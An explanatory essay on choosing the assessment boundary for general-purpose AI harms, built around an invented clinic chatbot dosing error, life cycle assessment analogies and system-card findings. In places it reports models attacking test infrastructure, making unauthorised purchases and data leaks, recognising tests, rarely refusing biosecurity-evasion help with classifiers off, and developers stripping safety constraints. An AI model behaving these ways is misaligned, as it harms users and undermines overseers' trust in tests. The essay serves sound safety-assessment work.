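# Where to draw the boundary when assessing harms of general-purpose AI models

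## Four candidate boundaries and a method that has faced the same choice

A general-purpose AI model, which some writers call a foundation model, can do many tasks and be built into many systems. Usually one company trains the model, others turn it into products, and still others deploy those products. The effects reach people who may never have used the model or the products. Anyone who assesses the model's harms has to decide where the thing they are assessing ends. That decision determines which tests to run and which evidence counts. It can also determine, before any test begins, which party will look responsible.

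In an invented case, a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a patient-advice chatbot. The firm writes the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, connects it to a reference work on medicines, adds a filter for forbidden topics and sells the chatbot to clinics under a brand name. One clinic puts the chatbot on its patient website, where a nurse reads the conversations on weekdays. On a Saturday evening, a patient with weak kidneys asks how much of a nerve-pain medicine to take. The chatbot gives the usual adult dose, which is too high for someone whose kidneys clear the medicine slowly. The patient takes that dose and ends up in hospital.

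### One wrong dose, four boundaries

The *model* is the trained network itself. An assessor who draws the boundary here judges what the network can do and tends to do under test. In the clinic's case, the assessor would put hundreds of dosing questions directly to the model and count how often it gives a figure without asking about age, weight or kidneys. The test would leave out the chatbot, the website, the brand and the nurse. A bad result would point to the developer and bear on every product that uses the same network, but a good result would not explain what happened to the patient.

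A *deployment* is a model that a particular operator has put to work for a particular purpose, with its own users, permissions and monitoring. The assessor now goes to the clinic and asks who can open the chatbot, whether those users include patients on medicines with a narrow safety margin, whether the chatbot can see their records, and why nobody reads the conversations between Friday evening and Monday morning. The findings are about that clinic and have little bearing on the one across town, which may run the same chatbot with a pharmacist on call.

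The software firm sits between the developer and the clinic, and its chatbot is the *product*, the finished, named system that people use, including its interface, tools, safeguards and marketing. Much of the product is a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. An assessor of the product tests the chatbot as sold, asking the patient's question in the patient's words, and then looks for the reason behind the answer. The standing instructions may tell the chatbot to be brief, or it may never retrieve the reference work's page on kidney disease. The assessor would attribute either problem to the firm.

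The *ecosystem* is all the systems, modified models, users, bystanders and institutions that a model reaches. At this boundary, the assessor asks how many other advice services rest on the same model and repeat the same error, whether clinics have closed their telephone lines since chatbots arrived, and whether any authority collects reports of wrong doses. The assessment may not hold any one party responsible. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts a method of hazard analysis to AI, presents this as an advantage because its boundary connects a loss to a network of people, teams, technical parts and institutions, whereas a narrower analysis might simply blame a developer. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) argues similarly that assessment of AI offered as a public good should extend beyond the single component to the larger system in which social, environmental and economic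 effects arise.

Product and deployment are easy to confuse because a company that runs its own chatbot is responsible for both. If a second clinic buys the chatbot, that is a new deployment of the same product. If the firm rewrites the standing instructions, it changes the product but not the model. If the firm swaps in a newer model under the old brand, patients see the same name, but an earlier test of the model no longer applies. The four boundaries also do not always fit one inside another. One model can be used in many products, one product can run on several models, and a hospital with its own engineers could deploy the model straight from the developer, with no commercial product in between.

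### Unsettled usage

Official documents mostly draw one boundary, between an "AI model" and an "AI system", rather than these four, and they draw it inconsistently. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 80 definitions by hand from governments, standards bodies and other organisations, and screened 896 academic papers and kept 37. They counted 83 definitions of AI system or a close synonym and 43 of AI model, with some double counting. Many of the model definitions described a model only by its relation to a system, or defined a special type, such as the general-purpose model, without defining the base term.

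Most of the official wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which took its scheme largely from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the OECD's 2019 scheme, a model was a representation of the system's surroundings that the rest of the system consulted before acting. By 2024 the OECD was defining it as the core component that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. Sun and colleagues found five formulations in the 2024 document, some of them conflicting, and the OECD concedes in it that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist". The OECD also deliberately left out liability. Loose wording does little damage in a voluntary framework, but it matters more in the EU's AI Act, whose definition of a system closely follows the OECD's, because the Act gives model providers different duties from the providers and deployers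 of systems.

Sun and colleagues propose a cleaner line between model and system. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to use them. A system adds an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. The software firm's standing instructions and its reference work on medicines therefore belong to the system, while a small add-on that the firm trained to adjust the network's behaviour would belong to the model. A filter could belong to either, depending on whether it has trained parameters of its own. The test can be used to decide where the model stops, but it does not separate product from deployment, so a rule about "AI systems" might concern the software firm, the clinic or both.

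Sun and colleagues still leave open whether the tools an AI agent uses are part of the system, and how much retraining makes a new model. European guidance suggests a threshold of one-third of the original training compute, but much lighter retraining can bypass a model's safety guardrails. Companies' own labels have also varied. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7, and Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering.

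Sun and colleagues recount a case from September 2025 in which a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers had built the app on another company's language model, and they argued that the model could already produce explicit text and that the app merely exposed it. The court looked at what they had done around the model and held them responsible. They had changed its standing instructions, weakened its safety constraints and designed the conversations to draw out explicit content. They appealed. The software firm in the clinic case could try the same defence, and an assessor who had tested only the model would have no evidence to rebut it.

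### Life cycle assessment and the litre of milk

Environmental analysts have argued for decades about where to draw such boundaries. Life cycle assessment (LCA) is a standardised method for adding up the environmental burdens of a product from raw materials to disposal. ISO 14040, an international standard from 2006, sets out its principles. BBSQ's *Environmental management* (2023), a draft national standard from the Bahamas, reproduces the text of ISO 14040 unchanged. ISO's *Environmental statements and programmes for products* (2026), which governs the environmental declarations that organisations publish about their products, still relies on the same principles. An assessment has four phases, in which the analyst sets the goal and scope, compiles an inventory of burdens, translates the inventory into effects such as global warming, and interprets the results.

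The calculation starts from a *functional unit*, the service to which the burdens relate. BBSQ's text uses drying hands as an example. Comparing one paper towel with one electric dryer is meaningless, so the analyst fixes a number of pairs of hands and works out how much paper or hot air it takes to dry them. For milk, the International Dairy Federation gives the example of a litre with a defined fat and protein content.

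The *system boundary* separates what an assessment counts from what it leaves out. In *System boundaries as epistemological and ethnographic problems*, Cederlöf and Hornborg use a litre of milk to show how far it can move. By their figure, a litre of semi-skimmed from a British supermarket contains 380 kilocalories, and an energy account with its boundary at the carton includes nothing else. Extending the boundary to the farm adds cattle feed, electricity for the milking machines and cooling tanks, detergents, and diesel for the tractor. Extending it further adds the fuel behind the electricity, the chemical plant, the milk tanker and the dairy. The next extension adds the energy used to make the tanker, the milking machine and the tractor. By then, they remark, the analyst is a long way from what anyone normally understands by milk.

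The tractor factory is still a serious candidate. BBSQ's text lists the manufacture, maintenance and decommissioning of capital equipment among the things to consider when setting a boundary. It describes an ideal in which the analyst follows every flow until only materials and energy taken directly from nature, or released directly to it, cross the boundary. It then allows the analyst to skip flows that will not significantly change the conclusions, but nobody knows for certain that a flow is small until somebody has estimated it. Cederlöf and Hornborg cite a study of forest products whose results depended entirely on the choice of boundary.

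The analyst divides the system inside the boundary into unit processes, the smallest steps for which there are figures, such as an hour of milking or a tanker's round. For each step, the analyst records the energy and materials that go in and the products, emissions and waste that come out, then scales the figures to one litre. The resulting list is the *inventory*.

Researchers already use the method on AI in its ordinary, environmental sense. Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues (2021), in *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment*, worked out which equipment to count for an AI service, from sensors to servers, and kept those direct burdens apart from the indirect ones that follow when people apply AI. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, observe that the functional unit depends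 on who is asking: a developer might choose a set of trained models, a customer a batch of answered queries. Their formula for the customer's cost comes, in words, to this:

cost per query = cost of running the query + its share of the hardware's manufacture + (experimentation + training) ÷ all queries over the model's lifetime

The last term shrinks as use grows, so a popular model looks less harmful per query than a rarely used one whose training had the same impact. Leaving out a term can also change the result drastically. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, had access to the developer's internal training logs for a speech model called Moshi. They found that training the final version, the only stage most reports cover, accounted for about 4 per cent of the environmental impact of creating the model.

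### Truncation, allocation and two kinds of question

A *truncation error* is the burden that an assessment omits because the analyst drew the system boundary too tightly. For example, an assessment of milk that stops at the farm gate omits the diesel used by the tanker. If an assessment of the wrong dose covers only the model, it similarly omits the fact that nobody was reading that weekend.

*Allocation* is the rule for dividing a burden among the products or parties that jointly cause it. A dairy cow yields milk and eventually meat, so the analyst has to decide how much of her feed to assign to each litre of milk, whether by mass, price or some other measure. For the wrong dose, the analyst would divide the harm among parties that include the developer, the software firm and the clinic.

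An *attributional* assessment uses a rule to assign a product a share of existing burdens, while a *consequential* assessment estimates how a decision changes total burdens. Ekvall (2020), in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, gives the example of a Swedish plant that produces both heat and electricity. An attributional study of the heat splits the plant's emissions between the two products. A consequential study counts the plant's emissions and the reduction in emissions at other power stations whose electricity it displaces. The Danish EPA's *Market information in life cycle assessment* gives the attributional question as "Who shall we blame for the way things are?" and the consequential question as what would have happened otherwise. For the clinic, the consequential question is how its patients would have fared with no chatbot at all.

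### A comparison between two kinds of assessment

This comparison is between two kinds of assessment. It does not treat a wrong dose as a form of pollution, and later sections test where it fails. The standard gives reasons both to try the comparison and to be careful with it. In BBSQ's text, a product can be a service or software, and the life cycle approach can extend to social and economic matters, although LCA typically leaves them out. But the text also distinguishes LCA from risk assessment, because LCA relates everything to a functional unit, and states that the results do not predict actual impacts or risks. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of 1,291 studies, makes a similar division, recommending LCA for AI's environmental burdens and mainly calling for more empirical research on the social ones.

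The method has a weakness here, because a chatbot's harms are harder to add up than the burdens of producing milk. Every litre of milk carries some burden, and the analyst can add the carbon dioxide from one litre to that from the next, but most of the chatbot's answers harm nobody. According to the standard, there is no scientific basis for combining even purely environmental burdens of different kinds into a single score, because the weights are value choices. A wrong dose and a leaked medical record are surely no easier to add together.

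## The case for assessing the model

If the developer's model in the clinic case gives the usual adult dose without asking about kidneys, every patient-advice product that runs on it starts with the same defect. An assessor who tests the model needs to find the defect only once, while one who tests each product has to find it again every time and may miss it in some. The effort of testing the model is also spread over every later use, much as the burden of training is spread over queries in a life cycle assessment.

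SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how this can work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had about three weeks with OpenAI's flagship model before its release in November 2026. One set of tasks asked the model for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI normally surrounds the model with classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous biological content. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the weakness, which would have appeared only where the classifiers failed or were absent.

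A correction to the model reaches a product's users only when the product moves to the corrected version, so the clinic's patients benefit only once the software firm updates its chatbot. The argument also applies only to defects in the shared model, not to a missing page on kidney disease in the firm's reference work.

### What the developer can see, and when

The developer usually knows the model better than anyone who buys access to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests, on some dangerous subjects, of a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse. Customers usually cannot run those tests. Even official testers may see less than the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examined GPT-6 Astra before release, found that up to 80 per cent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The developer's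 interest in a good result is a reason to bring in outside testers with deep access, but it does not justify testing something other than the model.

Assessing a model before release matters most when its weights are open, meaning that anyone can download the trained numbers and run the model on their own machines. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework for model providers, notes that the original developers then cannot effectively decommission the systems that others build. A developer who hosts a model can add a filter later or withdraw the model, but with open weights, the last chance to hold anything back comes before release. Individual operators can still test their own deployments, but a criminal who downloads the model has no reason to. Partnership on AI recommends that developers check before release whether further training could remove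 their safety features, since outsiders will be free to try.

Some capabilities matter regardless of who uses the model. OpenAI's security experts gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard research tools and the goal of breaking in, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, the model had found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts realised that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked the model to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. An assessor who checked one customer's permissions and staffing would learn very little about this danger.

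The wrong dose is a different kind of harm because it depended on who was asking. The case for drawing the boundary at the model is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks and biological weapons than for ordinary bad advice. People who argue about the boundary in general may have different harms in mind.

### Capabilities, tendencies and triggers

A capability test, one of the two main kinds of test developers run on a model, measures what the model can do at its best. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The model scored 55.78 per cent, while virologists who took the same test averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI set its warning line at 31 per cent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

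A test of tendencies measures what the model does when it has a choice. In one OpenAI test, the model works on an extremely hard hacking exercise where the goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers plant a second piece, which is easier to retrieve, in the surrounding test equipment, which the model should not attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, although OpenAI cautions that two planted targets in one kind of exercise provide limited evidence about other tasks.

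A capable model with good tendencies and a feeble model with bad ones may be equally unlikely to do damage, so the two results need combining somehow. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, offer a formula that makes the choice visible:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the model's safety score out of 100, *c* is its capability out of 100, and *w* is the weight that the reader gives to capability. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 scores 80 at *w* = 0, where only tendencies count, and 40 at *w* = 1, where only capability counts. At *w* = 0.5 it scores about 57. No experiment can determine the right value of *w*. Someone who worries that the model's weights will be stolen, or that users will retrain it, should choose a high value, because the model may lose its good tendencies in either case.

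Testing is expensive, so regulators need a way to decide which models require it. They often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold of 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. The Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, and gives its provider extra duties. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

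A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is nothing yet to test. But compute measures effort rather than danger. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and connecting an existing model to powerful tools can make it more dangerous with almost no extra compute. Partnership on AI counts a model as "frontier" if its parameters or computing resources greatly exceed current standards, but it gives no number and accepts other signs instead, such as an interface that lets the model act directly in the world. Compute seems defensible as a rule for deciding who must test, but it seems a poor substitute for testing.

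Developers also set capability thresholds, which do depend on test results. OpenAI's scheme has levels called High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, and the company's rules required safeguards even when its own staff used the model.

### What one system card counts

A developer reports such tests in a system card, which it publishes when it releases a model. Much of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is model-level assessment. OpenAI runs many of the tests without its outer safeguards, to check that the model's underlying behaviour is good enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards the company applies in production.

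| What OpenAI counts for GPT-6 Astra | What the count leaves out |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe answers to difficult requests, including attempts to trick the model out of refusing | How often unsafe answers occur in ordinary use, and how many the outer safeguards would stop |
| Quality of answers to health questions, on public benchmarks | The instructions, records and staff of any particular clinic |
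| Factual errors, in conversations that users had flagged as wrong | The error rate in ordinary conversations |
| Misaligned behaviour, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI | Behaviour in customers' hands, where the tasks differ |
| Unwanted contact between agents working on separate tasks | Contact between agents that serve the same user in the same coding software, which OpenAI has noticed in internal testing |
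| Biological, cyber and AI-research capabilities | What others might draw out with more training, more time or a different scaffold |

OpenAI acknowledges most of the gaps in the right-hand column. The card also deals with more than the model in places. OpenAI tests answers to teenagers with its protections for under-18s switched on, and it describes a monitoring system that covers only some of its interfaces.

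The software firm would learn from this card that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models serve clinicians, against 60.5 for its predecessor, after an adjustment for answer length. The firm most needs to know how the model behaves in its own product, but it cannot work out from those scores how often the model names a dose without asking about the patient's kidneys, let alone what it would do when instructed to be brief.

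### Why a low score proves little

OpenAI calls its capability results "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because different prompts, further training, longer runs or another scaffold could bring out more. A capability test can therefore show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, since someone else might get a result above the danger threshold even if the developer's best result was below it.

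The problem is illustrated by one of OpenAI's biological tests, which has 60 questions on practical know-how that matters for making biological weapons and a warning line of 80 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33 per cent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. The model's real knowledge lies somewhere between the two figures. OpenAI can calculate an upper limit on how much refusals lowered the score, but nobody can calculate a similar limit on how much all the scaffolds that outsiders might build could improve the model's performance.

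The product around a model can also lower its score. Anthropic had teams of experts attempt demanding scientific tasks with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the system card by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as reporting "significant operational issues" that came from particular product surfaces and tools and not necessarily from the model. The same model might have produced better results with better tools.

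Scores can also be too high, so "lower bound" needs care. GPT-6 Astra got full marks on a benchmark of known browser flaws, but in one task it failed to exploit the target flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI thinks exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. The model can do what it did in the test, but the score may overstate how well it would do on new problems. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and GPT-6 Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

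A low score is therefore weak assurance, but that weakness is also a reason for caution before release, and so for testing the model. Outsiders will have more time than the developer had, and there will be far more of them, so they will mostly discover any gap between *T* and *C* after the decision to release. For open weights that decision is final, so a careful developer should set the danger line some way below the level it fears. OpenAI did something like this for biology. GPT-6 Astra crossed three of the four warning lines for the High level, and OpenAI treated the model as High even though two of the three were on tests that may have become too easy.

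There is always another scaffold to try, but I think this reasoning would block every release only for a developer who has not said in advance what result would stop one.

 

Mowshowitz makes that complaint about Anthropic. He mostly agrees with its decisions on biology but wants to know what higher number would have triggered the next threshold.

### Context, and models that recognise a test

Critics who hold that AI safety is not a model property object to drawing the boundary around the model. OpenAI's card contains some evidence for them, because it shows that what a person can get from a model depends on the terms of access. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration attack on a software flaw under the ordinary safeguards, and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security defenders.

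Other figures in the card support drawing the boundary at the model. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with traps such as ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unauthorised purchases, data leaks and similar outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol produced them in 18.8 per cent of cases, or 8.0 per cent when its instructions told it when to ask for the user's approval. GPT-6 Astra produced them in 3.4 per cent of cases without those instructions and 3.0 per cent with them. The instructions helped the older model a good deal, but replacing the model helped more, and the instructions made little difference to the newer one. OpenAI designed these tests and trained GPT-6 Astra to take care over consequential actions, so the result may not carry over to workplaces it did not anticipate.

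A model-level test can also include some context. Emmerson and colleagues took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, reworded each in several ways, placed it in a simulated deployment, and tested 18 models on the resulting prompts. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only the worst response to each item instead of the average. Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a minimum can't exceed an average, and in a blind check only 83 per cent of the sampled changes preserved the original harm. Even so, a developer who reports only an average could be hiding some very poor answers.

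Simulation is also limited because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and he expects tests to become more misleading. This is a serious problem for tests of tendencies, but moving the boundary outwards does not remove it. A staged test of the clinic's chatbot could mislead in the same way, and only observing real use avoids the problem.

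### What researchers have chosen to measure

Academic researchers, too, have concentrated on the model. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the measures that computing researchers had proposed for 11 ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy and trust. Its 257 papers came from a search of two large databases, covering January 2017 to August 2023, and from citations and expert recommendations. The review recorded which part of an AI system each of the 791 measures in those papers examined.

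Of the measures, 57.3 per cent examined the model and 42.6 per cent its output, but only 25.4 per cent examined the interaction between users and output, and 16.2 per cent the data or input. The shares overlap because one measure can examine several parts. Few measures captured interactions across the parts, yet Rismani and colleagues argue that parts that each work as intended can cause harm in combination. In the clinic, a brief answer and an unstaffed weekend might each have been harmless alone.

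The review is good evidence of what researchers habitually do, but weaker evidence of current practice at AI companies, because its database search ended in August 2023 and it covered peer-reviewed papers rather than system cards. Researchers also did not always assess the model alone. Of the trust measures, 96.4 per cent examined users' interaction with the output, presumably because trust is hard to measure without asking users. A defender of the model boundary can accept all of this and still argue that the model needs testing first. The review's finding counts more against the stronger claim that good component scores add up to a safe system.

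### Who bears the burden

Drawing the boundary at the model puts most of the work on the developer, who pays for the tests, waits for the results and takes the blame if they are bad. Developers of open models have the heaviest burden because they must anticipate uses they cannot stop. Regulators have an easier task because they supervise a few developers instead of thousands of firms and clinics.

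The software firm and the clinic can both avoid further scrutiny by pointing to the developer's model card and treating the question of safety as closed, although nobody has tested the chatbot's instructions or asked who reads the conversations on a Saturday. Partnership on AI tries to prevent this by telling providers that downstream developers' own risk evaluations remain important. The developer also benefits, because once its model has passed the assessment, it can describe the wrong dose as a customer's mistake.

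## The case for assessing each deployment

Engineers who assess the safety of a self-driving car ask where it will drive, including the road layout, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on large language models, which mostly looks at what a model might do in any setting. People who draw the boundary at the deployment want AI assessment to follow the older, downstream practice. The answer that put the clinic's patient in hospital on a Saturday might have done no damage at a clinic across town with a pharmacist on call, and testing the model alone would not reveal that difference.

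### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general argument in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on how somebody uses it. The model often has no information about that use, and a person with bad intentions can leave the incriminating part out of the request. Better training cannot supply the missing information. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can determine whether a model is safe by examining the model alone.

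Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a document. The malicious part is in the document, which the attacker never shows the model. A developer who wanted the model to refuse every phishing email would have to make it refuse to write emails. Disinformation is similar, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

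For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the dangerous information was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. This argument is now dated, because GPT-6 Astra outscored virologists on troubleshooting experiments, which suggests that models can help with some of the laboratory work. Their point about context still holds, because a vaccine researcher might ask the same troubleshooting questions as a terrorist.

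Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for testing models. They want red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would put most defences outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

### O'Keefe's reply, and what is left in dispute

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agreed with several of the essay's points but objected to its blanket claim. He argued that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that deciding which takes skill and careful thought.

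The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that models should refuse to produce them. They originally gave intimate images made without consent as another example, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured has consented. They added that many developers block all nude images anyway, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff.

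That concession narrows the dispute considerably. A harm can depend on context and still be worth stopping inside the model, if refusing the whole category would hinder legitimate users only a little. Refusing all nude images hinders some artists, while refusing all emails would make the model nearly useless. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much refusal would hinder legitimate users, which has to be argued category by category. Synthetic biology is the hardest category because both the harm and the loss to legitimate users from refusing are very large.

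Checks on users can also supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes such checks, for example proof that a user belongs to a particular institution, because context inferred from the request is easy to fake. OpenAI's programme for approved security defenders, under which GPT-6 Astra completes far more requests for attack code, is based on the same idea. The developer runs the check, but who the user is remains part of the deployment.

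None of this settles the clinic case, since Narayanan and Kapoor expressly exclude over-reliance on flawed medical advice from their argument and say that studying models makes sense there. A patient, unlike a phisher, wants the model to have the context, and would probably answer truthfully if the chatbot asked about kidneys. Supporters of the deployment boundary therefore need evidence that users' circumstances change how safe an answer is, and that the model often lacks information about those circumstances.

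### The same advice for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested the first of these points in *Safe for Whom?*. They wrote 48 questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Healthcare and finance professionals invented profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once for each person profiled.

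Without a profile, the health answers averaged about 5, or "safe" on the scale. With a profile, the three models' averages ranged from 5.12 to 5.36 for people with low vulnerability, from 4.01 to 4.54 for medium and from 2.82 to 3.03 for high. Scores for financial advice dropped similarly for the most vulnerable people.

One question was how to lose weight without a gym. The model recommended eating slightly less than the body burns and weighing oneself once or twice a week. The judge scored this answer as safe for an unknown reader. The profile described a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, and for whom weighing and restricting food could trigger a relapse. The answer included advice for people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end.

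In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts about the person to the question. For the most vulnerable people, five facts cut the gap between the two scores for Claude Sonnet 4's health advice from 2.22 points to 1.44, leaving almost two-thirds of it.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Nobody checked the judge's scores against those of human experts. When the judge scored with a profile, Kempermann and colleagues also instructed it that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the rules suggested, which could account for as much as half of the two-point drop. They deliberately chose questions whose best answer depends on the user's circumstances, so the experiment cannot show how common such questions are. A developer could also run the same test before release. The study therefore supports considering users'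 circumstances more clearly than it supports assessing the model separately at every clinic, although only the clinic knows which patients it has.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied whether users give a model the relevant facts. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and did so less often than the people using their usual methods. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information.

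Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with simulated patients, who did much better. How successfully the simulated patients named conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how successfully real people did, which is a problem for developers who hope to reproduce deployments in a laboratory. The three models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at getting the necessary information from users. But newer products have not fully removed the difficulty. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health's advice on borderline cases shifted when family or friends played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care.

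Users are only one part of a deployment. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions, which differed in the reference material the models received. The condition explained 45 per cent of the variation in high-risk errors, while model family explained only 8 per cent.

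This comparison overstates how much the deployment matters. In two of the conditions, the models received explanations written by clinicians who already knew the right answer, which no working clinic could supply. Those explanations on their own cut high-risk errors from 12.0 to 2.6 per cent, while ordinary retrieval from a medical reference site cut them only to 9.6 per cent. A family can also contain models of very different sizes, so the choice of model may matter more than the 8 per cent figure suggests. And in the clinic case, the software firm chooses the reference work, so some of this effect is due to the product.

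### What an assessor would examine at the clinic

An assessor of the deployment would spend little time testing the chatbot and a good deal of time asking questions.

| Matter | What the assessor asks | Who has the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Which patients can open the chatbot, and how many of them have weak kidneys? | The clinic, in its patient records |
| Permissions | Can the chatbot see test results? May it name a dose, or only refer the patient to someone? | The clinic and the software firm, in their settings |
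| Staff oversight | Who reads the conversations, how soon, and can that person reach the patient? | The clinic, in its staff rota |
| Monitoring | Does anybody count the answers that name a dose, or notice when the firm changes the model? | The software firm, in its logs |
| Complaints | How does a patient report a bad answer, and does the report reach the firm and the developer? | The clinic, in its complaints file |

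The assessor would soon find that nobody reads the conversations at weekends. The clinic could respond the same day by switching the chatbot off on Friday evening or by sending every question about doses to a telephone line. Neither step requires a new model, and both would also protect patients from faults nobody has discovered yet. This is probably the best practical argument for drawing the boundary at the deployment. But the assessor would not learn why the chatbot gave the usual adult dose, and the chatbot at the clinic across town would still have the same fault.

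The findings can also go out of date even if the clinic changes nothing, since a clinic that passed its assessment in March may be running a different model by June. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates outside the system owner's control among the reasons traditional safety arguments fail for AI.

### Who would have to supply the data

An assessment that follows real use needs records from several parties. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya identify four kinds of information that these parties could collect and share after release: how people use a model, indicators of its effects on society, incidents and policy violations, and user feedback. They suggest the companies running applications may be best placed to collect usage data, and model providers may be best placed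 to combine and publish it.

At present, the organisations involved tend not to share this information. The clinic knows that a patient went to hospital but not whether the same thing happened elsewhere. The software firm has conversations from every clinic, but privacy rules and contracts may prevent it from sharing them. The developer may see the requests that pass through its servers but not hear about the hospital admission. Pratt and Tanjaya found that model providers gather some such information but generally do not share it, even in aggregate. Disclosure can expose trade secrets or attract lawsuits, and without agreed responsibilities each organisation can say that another is responsible.

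They recommend standard templates, contracts that allow data sharing, access for trusted outside researchers, and national bodies to monitor models after release. Much of this would work for the clinic. It could remove the patient's name from a report and send it to the firm, which could pass it on to the developer, if people at each stage had a duty to send or read it.

### Thousands of small deployers

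A clinic with one nurse watching the chatbot is unlikely to employ anyone who can assess it. Even hospitals struggle to assess much older technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of US hospitals on software that predicts, for example, which patients will deteriorate. Among hospitals using such software in 2024, 76 per cent of those in larger groups had checked its accuracy on local data, apparently for all or most of their models, compared with 41 per cent of independent hospitals. For monitoring after installation, the figures were 62 and 38 per cent. The survey did not cover chatbots, but a small clinic is unlikely to do better with a technology that is harder to assess.

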